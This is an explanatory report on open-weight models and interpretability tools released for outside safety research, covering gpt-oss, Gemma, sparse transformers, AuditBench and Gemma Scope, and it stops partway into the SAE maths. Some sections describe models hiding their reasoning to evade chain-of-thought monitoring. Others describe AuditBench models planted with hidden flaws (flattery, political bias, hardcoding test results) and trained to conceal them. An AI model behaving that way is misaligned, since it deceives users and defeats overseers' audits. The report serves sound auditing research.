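# Open models and interpretability tools that frontier AI labs release for outside safety research

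## What do frontier labs keep to themselves, and what do they release for research?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has this file can run the model, inspect its workings while it runs, and train it further. The labs keep the weights of their strongest models private, so Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's product or programming interface.

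The same labs also release some models and tools. Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma family of smaller models, and OpenAI published two models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. Anthropic has not published any Claude model, but it has released several tools for interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The tools in particular help people who study AI safety in universities, in non-profit groups or on their own. These outside researchers can study much less than researchers at the labs can, and this difference is the inside-outside gap.

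### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the gpt-oss models. They are transformers, like nearly all current language models, and their published dimensions are a convenient worked example.

First the program cuts the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table, which gives a list of 2,880 numbers per token. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token position through all its layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and gpt-oss-20b has 24.

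Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the model that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel (64 in gpt-oss), which pick up different relations between tokens. An induction head, for instance, continues a pattern that has occurred before. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows one in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on a text that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*. At each token of the name, the head attends to whatever followed that token last time, which is usually what should come next.

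Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that works on each position separately: roughly, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies again. Most of the weights sit here. In gpt-oss-120b the MLPs hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion weights, and attention holds just under 1 billion. (The model splits each MLP into 128 "experts" and uses only four of them for any one token, so about 5.1 billion weights take part at each step.)

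Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ updates the residual stream $h$ like this:

$$a_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = a_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(a_\ell)$$

where the attention term also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. The plus signs matter. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, and as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, point out, what any single layer adds is typically a small fraction of the total. A fairly large error in one layer's output therefore does little harm, while a large error in the stream itself damages everything downstream, because earlier layers have no other channel to later ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

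An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In gpt-oss-120b, the residual stream alone gives 36 × 2,880 = 103,680 numbers per token, or over 100 million for a thousand-token prompt. Nobody can read these numbers directly, but the middle layers hold content that never reaches the output. For example, a Qwen model can correctly answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has without writing out any reasoning. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, shows "spiders" at the top of a readout from inside the model, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

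All of this requires the weights. Activations aren't stored in the weights file. A computer produces them when it runs the model on a particular input, and they are gone when the run ends. To read an activation, a researcher has to run the model and copy the numbers out at the right layer. To change one, the researcher has to pause the run at that layer, add or remove a direction, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. Some tools also need derivatives, which measure how much a small change at, say, layer 20 would shift the final output. Computing them means working backwards through every later layer. The interface to a closed model returns only the final output, and quite different internal computations can produce the same word.

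A researcher can experiment on a model without having its weights if someone who has them is willing to run the experiment. Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin founded and Anthropic helps fund, works this way for open models. Visitors inspect and alter activations through a browser, and the site does the computing. A lab could in principle offer the same for a closed model without releasing the weights.

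### Four kinds of access

With the most restricted kind of access, researchers can only send text to a model and read its replies. They can measure how often it refuses or lies, and try to break its safeguards. This is enough for a lot of useful work on behaviour, but they can only guess why the model behaves as it does.

Hosted fine-tuning also lets researchers alter a copy of a closed model. They upload examples, the developer trains the copy on them, and the researchers query it through the usual interface. They could deliberately train a flaw into the copy and test how far it spreads into unrelated behaviour. But they cannot see what changed inside the copy, and the developer decides which training data to accept.

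Anyone can download a model released with open weights. The gpt-oss-120b file is 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 GB of memory. Users can run any experiment on the model's activations and train it further in any way, including to remove its safeguards. OpenAI notes that it cannot revoke access once attackers have such a model, which is one reason labs are selective about what they publish. Licences also vary. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, lists gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Gemma 1 to 3 had custom terms that let Google restrict use.

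Open weights differ from open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the recipe for its training data. The gpt-oss model card, a typical example, mentions "trillions of tokens", a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, a filter against hazardous biology and a cutoff of June 2024. These details are not enough to rebuild the dataset or check whether it contained a particular document.

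Full openness means releasing the weights, the training data, the code and preferably the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The standard example is Olmo, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2). In November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with checkpoints, code and training logs. A researcher can go back to the point where an ability first appears, change the training recipe and train again from there. Lambert, who helped build Olmo and openly advocates full openness, places NVIDIA's Nemotron models between open weights and full openness because NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

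### Five parts of the gap

Access to weights is only one advantage that researchers inside a lab have over those outside. The gap between them is easier to understand when split into five parts, because a release can close one part and leave the others unchanged.

The most obvious thing frontier labs keep to themselves is the model itself. On the capability index that Mozilla reproduces for 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open, and Mozilla puts the lag between open and closed at about four and a half months. The models that outsiders can conveniently study are a good deal further behind than the ones they can download, because ready-made interpretability tools mostly don't exist for the open models near the top, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of tools for models with up to 27 billion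 weights. In July 2026 the largest model in Neuronpedia's collection of ready-made "lenses" was a 70-billion-weight Llama from Meta.

Some labs release a model's weights but keep its training data private. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, for no apparent reason. Anthropic reports that a tool for translating activations into words helped its researchers find the training data responsible. An outsider with the same tool and the weights might have found an internal sign of the problem, but could not have searched the training data for its cause. Researchers studying gpt-oss or Gemma face the same limit, while those studying Olmo can search its training data, which is public.

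Labs' interpretability tools include both software and trained components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary fits one place in one model. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the SAE studies on modern models used proprietary models, which made it difficult for other researchers to build on the work. A published dictionary for Claude would be of little use to anyone without Claude's activations. Labs can more usefully release the method, or a version of the tool that they have trained on an open model, and nearly all the releases so far take one of these two forms.

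The fourth part, computing power, varies widely between tools. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, or about 240 years on a single one. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3, and stored around 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Few universities could do that, so a release of finished SAEs gives researchers the benefit of the lab's computing power as much as its knowledge. The Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words, takes far less computing, and Anthropic fitted it on a thousand prompts. A volunteer, Caleb DeLeeuw, trained an early version of Anthropic's activation-to-text tool for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics card with 4 GB of memory.

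The last category is records of real use, which show what people ask the models and how the models respond. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold this data and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot, it let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results, which they analysed independently. This is an improvement on reading whatever the labs choose to publish, but outsiders still cannot take one worrying conversation and examine the model's activations at the point where it went wrong. That has become ordinary work inside Anthropic, where the interpretability team lists investigating actual incidents among its main activities (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

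### The releases so far

The table lists the main releases in order, with some smaller ones from 2026. One of the smaller releases is a viewer for an experimental OpenAI model, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They warn that nobody has fully validated it yet. The most recent entry is Ayonrinde and Lindsey's (2026) refinement of the Jacobian lens, in *Circuits Updates*.

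| Date | Lab | Release | Works on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope: more than 400 SAEs | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, part of 27B) | Lieberum and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Anthropic (Fellows programme) | circuit-tracer: a library for drawing attribution graphs, maps of which internal components influenced an output | Open models, at first Gemma 2 2B | Neuronpedia |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss: weights of two reasoning models | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI |
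| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2: SAEs, plus transcoders (sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer) | Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | McDougall and colleagues |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Viewer for a weight-sparse transformer, a model with most weights at zero | OpenAI's own small model of Python code | Lin and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders (NLAs): one model puts an activation into words, another rebuilds the activation from them | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B; training code for others | Lin and Chanin |
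| June 2026 | Anthropic | HeadVis: a browser for attention heads | 37 open models | Lin and Chanin |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Jacobian lens: a linear map from an activation to words the model is disposed to say | 36 open models with ready-made lenses | Neuronpedia |
| October 2026 | Anthropic (Fellows programme) | J++ lens: a Jacobian lens that discards noisy data | Open models; demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B | Ayonrinde and Lindsey |

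The fourth column lists no closed models. Anthropic has released the most tools, all for other companies' models (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen). When its researchers report something they found inside Claude with one of these tools, outsiders can use the same code to look for the same thing in Gemma, but they can't check the finding about Claude.

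## Which models have the labs released, and what can researchers do with them?

Outside researchers don't have the weights of Claude, Gemini or the main GPT models, so they work with substitutes. gpt-oss and Gemma are general-purpose models that people also use for coding or chat, and researchers use them as released. A few other models exist mainly to be studied. OpenAI has trained small models whose internal connections a person can trace by hand. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to work on safety for some months with mentors at the company, has published models with deliberately added flaws.

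### gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were its first language models with published weights since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the release would "enable new kinds of research". Safety researchers care about the models largely because outsiders can look inside them and their training resembled that of OpenAI's own products. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025), the training used reinforcement learning and techniques from the company's most advanced internal models, including o3. The larger model scores close to o4-mini, a closed model of the same period, on most benchmarks (90.0% against 93.0% on MMLU, a test of college-level knowledge).

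Both models are mixtures of experts, with 128 experts per layer in gpt-oss-120b and 32 in gpt-oss-20b. A matrix $W$, the router, gives every expert a score $r_e$ for the current token. The model runs only the four experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs $E_e(x)$, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

$$r = Wx, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{top4}} \frac{\exp(r_e)}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{top4}}\exp(r_j)}\;E_e(x)$$

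gpt-oss-20b therefore uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion weights for any one token. This design reduces the compute needed to run the models but makes them somewhat awkward to study. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream, the router may pick a different expert, and the output then jumps where an ordinary MLP's output would change smoothly. But the router's choices are easy to record, and they show which parts of the model a given input uses.

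Memory is a constraint too. OpenAI stores the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, so gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB processor. Further training usually requires 16 bits per weight. At that precision, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 234 GB and needs several processors, while gpt-oss-20b takes up 42 GB and still fits on one. A university group that wants to alter a model rather than just run it will normally pick gpt-oss-20b.

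Users of gpt-oss-120b choose between low, medium and high reasoning effort by putting a short phrase in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Higher effort makes the model write a longer chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes its answer. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gets 50.4% right at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. This setting makes it easy for researchers to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the weights and the question the same, so any difference in the activations must come from that change.

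The chain of thought is probably the most useful part of the gpt-oss release for safety. OpenAI's commercial products show users at most a summary of it, but with gpt-oss anyone can read all of it. OpenAI says in the model card that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, so training did not reward or punish the model for the content of its reasoning. Training still rewarded correct answers, which indirectly favoured whatever reasoning led to them. OpenAI had found in earlier research that models under pressure to avoid "bad thoughts" can learn to hide their thinking and misbehave anyway, and it wanted outsiders to be able to study how well monitoring the reasoning works. Without that pressure, the reasoning can contain invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so OpenAI advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

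Researchers can also edit the reasoning. gpt-oss writes its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separately labelled channels, so a program can detect where each begins and ends. A researcher can stop the model partway through its reasoning, replace a sentence and let it continue, to see whether the answer depends on that sentence.

The model card documents some weaknesses that nobody has explained. In one test, the system prompt forbids the model to write "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user tries to make the model write it anyway. o4-mini passes 92% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78% and gpt-oss-20b 64%. Yet both gpt-oss models resist known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI writes that more research is needed to understand the difference, and people outside the company can do some of it because the weights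 are available.

OpenAI released only the finished reasoning models. It withheld the training data, the intermediate checkpoints, and the pretrained versions that existed before it taught the models to reason and follow instructions. It also withheld the versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had fine-tuned for biology and hacking to test how dangerous misuse could get. The lack of pretrained versions limits researchers most. If they find an internal signal that precedes a refusal, for example, they can't tell whether it was already there after pretraining or later training created it.

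In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in the same two sizes. These are gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify content. A user supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a given text breaks it. Researchers can at least compare these models with the originals to study the effects of this one kind of training. OpenAI does not seem to have released a general successor to gpt-oss. The new models on its list of releases from late September to early November 2026 are all closed products. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b as the test workload for a chip it had designed, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

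### Is the answer already there before the reasoning starts?

Monitoring a model's chain of thought is only useful if the reasoning helps produce the answer. A model might instead arrive at its answer while processing the question and then write a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this in several models, including gpt-oss-20b, with an experiment that researchers could not run through a closed model's interface.

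The experiment begins at the last moment before the model writes any reasoning. At that point the researchers copy the residual stream at each layer. Then they let the model reason as usual and note its final answer. After many questions, they train a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that tries to predict the final answer from the early activation $h$. A linear probe just computes a weighted sum:

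$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A high score $s$ predicts one answer and a low score predicts the other. The researchers test the probes on questions not used in training and measure success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random case of the first answer higher than a random case of the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A good probe would show that information about the answer is present early, but the model might not use it. So the researchers also steer the model. They push the activation along the direction $v$ that separates the two answers,

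$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

let the model reason from there, and count how often its final answer flips. As a control they push in a direction at right angles to $v$. Any large push might disturb the model enough to change some answers, and only flips beyond the control's rate count as evidence.

In ordinary instruction-tuned models, without special training in reasoning, the probes did well and steering changed the answers. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably worse on every dataset except Anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9, and steering flipped barely more answers than the control did. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning models work out most answers in the chain of thought, which would help anyone who wants to monitor it.

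The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. When a probe predicts poorly, the direction it finds is unreliable, so steering along it should have little effect even if the model had already computed its answer in some other form. Only one dataset, Anachronisms, is informative here.

Other work on gpt-oss also finds early information about the model's eventual action or answer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses probes to predict which action gpt-oss-20b will take on two tool-use benchmarks. The probes predict the action accurately before the model has written any tokens. Their accuracy then dips early in the reasoning and recovers towards the end, at both medium and high reasoning effort. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on multiple-choice questions from MMLU can read the final answer early from about two thirds of gpt-oss's layers. On GPQA Diamond, which has much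 harder science questions, the answer becomes readable only gradually as the text goes on.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that they depend on the task. When a model only has to recall something or decide whether to call a tool, much of the answer may be present from the start, and the reasoning may add little. Hard science questions seem to need the reasoning. If so, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would work best on hard tasks and could miss decisions simple enough for the model to make without it. All three studies required access to activations, and the steering experiment also required changing them during a run.

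### Gemma

Google DeepMind has released several generations of Gemma. Researchers mostly use the last three:

| Generation | Sizes | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's own Gemma terms |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 31B, and a 26B mixture of experts | Apache 2.0 |

Because the models come in a range of sizes, a researcher can develop a method on one that runs on a laptop and then check whether the result holds in another that is ten times as large and has a similar design and training.

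Gemma models also come in pairs, which gpt-oss lacks. The pretrained model has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned model is the same network after further training to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Suppose a researcher wants to know what that further training did. They can feed the same text to both models and subtract one set of activations from the other, and what remains is the effect of the training. The pretrained version is also a clean starting point for someone who wants to try a different way of teaching a model to behave. (There is a small trap for beginners: the two versions end their output with different special tokens, and anyone who fine-tunes one of them has to add the right one to the training examples.)

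Gemma 4 performs much better than Gemma 3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 31B model scores 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B, and that the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B overall with about a tenth of the weights. Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from a new thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can switch this mode on or off to compare the same model with and without reasoning.

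The 31B model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights to process every token. It gives researchers a strong reasoning model as an alternative to gpt-oss, without the complications of a router. It takes up 64 GB at full precision, and Google DeepMind also publishes a compressed version that takes up 19 GB. In the two smallest models, each layer has its own embedding table, where it looks up the current token. These tables hold 2.34 billion weights in the smallest model, about half of its total. This matters for interpretability because later layers get some information about the token directly, not only through the residual stream.

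Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the models for any purpose, provided they keep the licence and mark their changes. Under the earlier terms, anyone who passed on a modified Gemma had to impose Google's restrictions on the next user. This was a particular nuisance for safety researchers, who often publish altered models, sometimes with flaws they trained in on purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss also uses Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy added.

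Gemma is linked to Gemini, Google DeepMind's closed model, through people, tools and testing, which makes it plausible that the two behave alike in some ways. However, Google DeepMind does not claim that they share weights, or that Gemma is a scaled-down copy of any particular Gemini. The first technical report, *Gemma* (2024), has the subtitle "Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology", and its acknowledgements thank the Gemini teams for safety, infrastructure and evaluation. Google DeepMind states that Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.5 and goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini models. It ran those evaluations without the filters usually added to a commercial product, so the results describe the model alone.

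### Models with most of their weights at zero

gpt-oss and Gemma are hard to understand for the same reason as any other language model. Each neuron connects to thousands of others and responds to a jumble of unrelated things. Most interpretability tools try to untangle this after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the opposite approach at OpenAI and trained models that are less tangled to begin with.

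The researchers train a small transformer on Python code in the usual way, but after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They keep a smaller fraction of the weights as training goes on, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand ends up nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that it can read from and write to only a few places in the model. This makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons, so it tends to use only a few for each concept.

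To see whether this helps, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, for example whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called the circuit. They attached an on/off switch to each node (a neuron, or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes) and trained the switches to keep the error low with as few nodes on as possible. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, rather than at zero, so that it carries no information about the current input.

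At equal performance, the circuits in sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models. The researchers checked that the circuit alone could do the task when they froze everything else, and that the model did badly when they froze only the circuit.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works roughly the way a programmer would solve the problem. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The next nine or so layers play no part. Then an attention head at the end of the string attends to the position where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there, and the model outputs the matching mark.

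A more interesting circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it sits inside another list. An attention head keeps track of this by averaging. If $b_i$ is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head computes roughly

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i$$

over the $n$ tokens so far, and a later head checks whether $d$ is above a threshold. Anyone who looks at this formula can see how to break it. An average falls as the text gets longer, so a very long nested list should bring $d$ below the threshold, and the model should then write one bracket where it needs two. It does. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, and they do. Gao and colleagues found that the long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. I count this as better evidence of understanding than the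 size of the circuits, because the researchers predicted errors that they had not yet observed, and the prediction carried over to models they had not taken apart.

The sparse models are not fully transparent, though. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find if researchers didn't already know which task to look for. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, and each took about a day even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

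The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve that trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion weights. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger models.

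They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. These results are promising, but two examples on a four-layer model are not enough to establish a method.

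OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the paper, the circuits for each task and code for viewing them. Other researchers have started to build on this release. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have a describable function. In OpenAI's coding model and in a sparse model trained on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, a far larger fraction than in dense models. A university could not easily have run this study on its own models, because sparse training is expensive.

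### Models with planted flaws

A tool that looks for hidden flaws is hard to test on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what flaws the model has. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be fine or the tool may be bad. Researchers therefore test these tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The largest public collection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program with co-authors at Anthropic. It contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, and the team also released a version of each built from the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

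Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user constantly, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and writing code that passes tests by hardcoding the expected results. The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour, then told these models that they are PRISM-4.

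After this, many of the models described their behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy. So the team used an automated system to get the models to admit their behaviour, and had another model rewrite the replies without the admissions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies. They trained the other half on these replies with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original admissions and makes the behaviour much harder to detect. The 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment.

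The investigator in these tests is itself an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent has a practical advantage over people. In an earlier exercise, three out of four human teams found a planted objective in a model, but people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. The agent chats with the target, uses whatever extra tool it has, and writes up to 25,000 tokens before it must submit ten guesses. It succeeds if any of the ten is right, which is a fairly generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. These are some of the overall success rates:

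| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

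The best three tools don't use activations. In raw text completion, the agent drops the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of text. With simulated user messages, the agent has the model write the user's side of the conversation, which can reveal what kind of conversations it trained on. The agent discovered the model that is nice to Anthropic staff this way, because the model kept writing users who said they worked at Anthropic. In the models that had trained on conversations and then on clean replies, the agent found this behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, while none of the tools that read activations helped.

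Sheshadri and colleagues call these black-box tools because they need only text in and text out. But many commercial interfaces require the chat format and don't let customers write the start of the model's reply or have the model generate the user's turn. Some of the most effective black-box methods are therefore easiest to use on a model with open weights.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. On the easiest group, models trained on documents and then on clean replies, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with KTO training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder from the company Goodfire helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which pointed it to concepts such as AI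 governance. With either of two black-box tools, the agent found it in 15.

The agent is part of the problem. For the model that hardcodes test results, the autoencoder surfaced a concept related to the input and output format of programming competitions. This was a strong hint, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering caused a different problem, because the steered models' answers described faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools, so the ranking may change.

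The training method used to plant the flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. A tool tested only on the easiest group would look far better than it is. The flaws in all 56 models may also be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually over months of ordinary training. Narrow training of this sort tends to leave a small, recognisable trace in a model's activations, and ordinary training might not.

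The team released the training data and the code for making the models along with the weights, so researchers can look up what caused each planted behaviour, which they can't do for anything they find in gpt-oss or Gemma. They should still check that the behaviour is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against unmodified Qwen 3 14B, using criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified model, by at least 20 percentage points at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Seven models passed. If a detection tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the model rarely shows the behaviour, not that the tool missed it.

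## What is in Gemma Scope, and how does it work?

Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models and released for anyone to download. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version, for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024. Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, followed in December 2025. An SAE describes an activation with a few entries from its dictionary, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, one entry for Gemma 3 becomes active on words such as "discounted" and "Nigerian Prince" in text about online scams.

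### Why not read the neurons directly?

An MLP layer is already divided into neurons, each with one value per token. Researchers can try to find out what a neuron does by comparing the texts on which its value is high, but these texts often have very little in common. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard name for this, polysemanticity, and the usual hypothesis about its cause, superposition. On this hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space, with slight overlap between the directions.

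The geometry makes this plausible. Vectors of $n$ numbers can point in at most $n$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers per token, and a language model presumably needs more than 3,584 concepts. But an enormous number of directions can be almost at right angles, and they hardly interfere with each other as long as only a few are in use at once. The cosine between two directions is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide, and for two random directions in 3,584 dimensions its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$. With concepts stored this way, each number in the vector contributes to many of them, so one number on its own is uninformative.

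Some researchers now dispute that neurons are this hard to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the company Goodfire, find that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If they are right, there is less need for dictionaries of what MLPs compute. Their finding doesn't apply to the residual stream, which has no neurons. Each number in the stream is a running total of what every layer has added, and there is no particular reason for any one of them to stand for anything.

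An SAE tries to recover the directions from examples, without anyone listing the concepts in advance.

### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

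Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are matrices, $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In Gemma Scope, $M$ ranges from about 16,000 to about a million. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction $d_i$ of length 1, so the decoder just adds up directions in the amounts that the encoder has chosen:

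$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Lieberum and colleagues call an entry in this dictionary a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the concept inside the model that the latent ideally matches. The distinction is worth keeping because a latent can match a concept poorly.

Both suites use a function called JumpReLU for $\sigma$. Every latent $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$. If the encoder's score $z_i$ for that latent is above the threshold, the score passes through unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero:

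$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z)_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to make the following loss small, averaged over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

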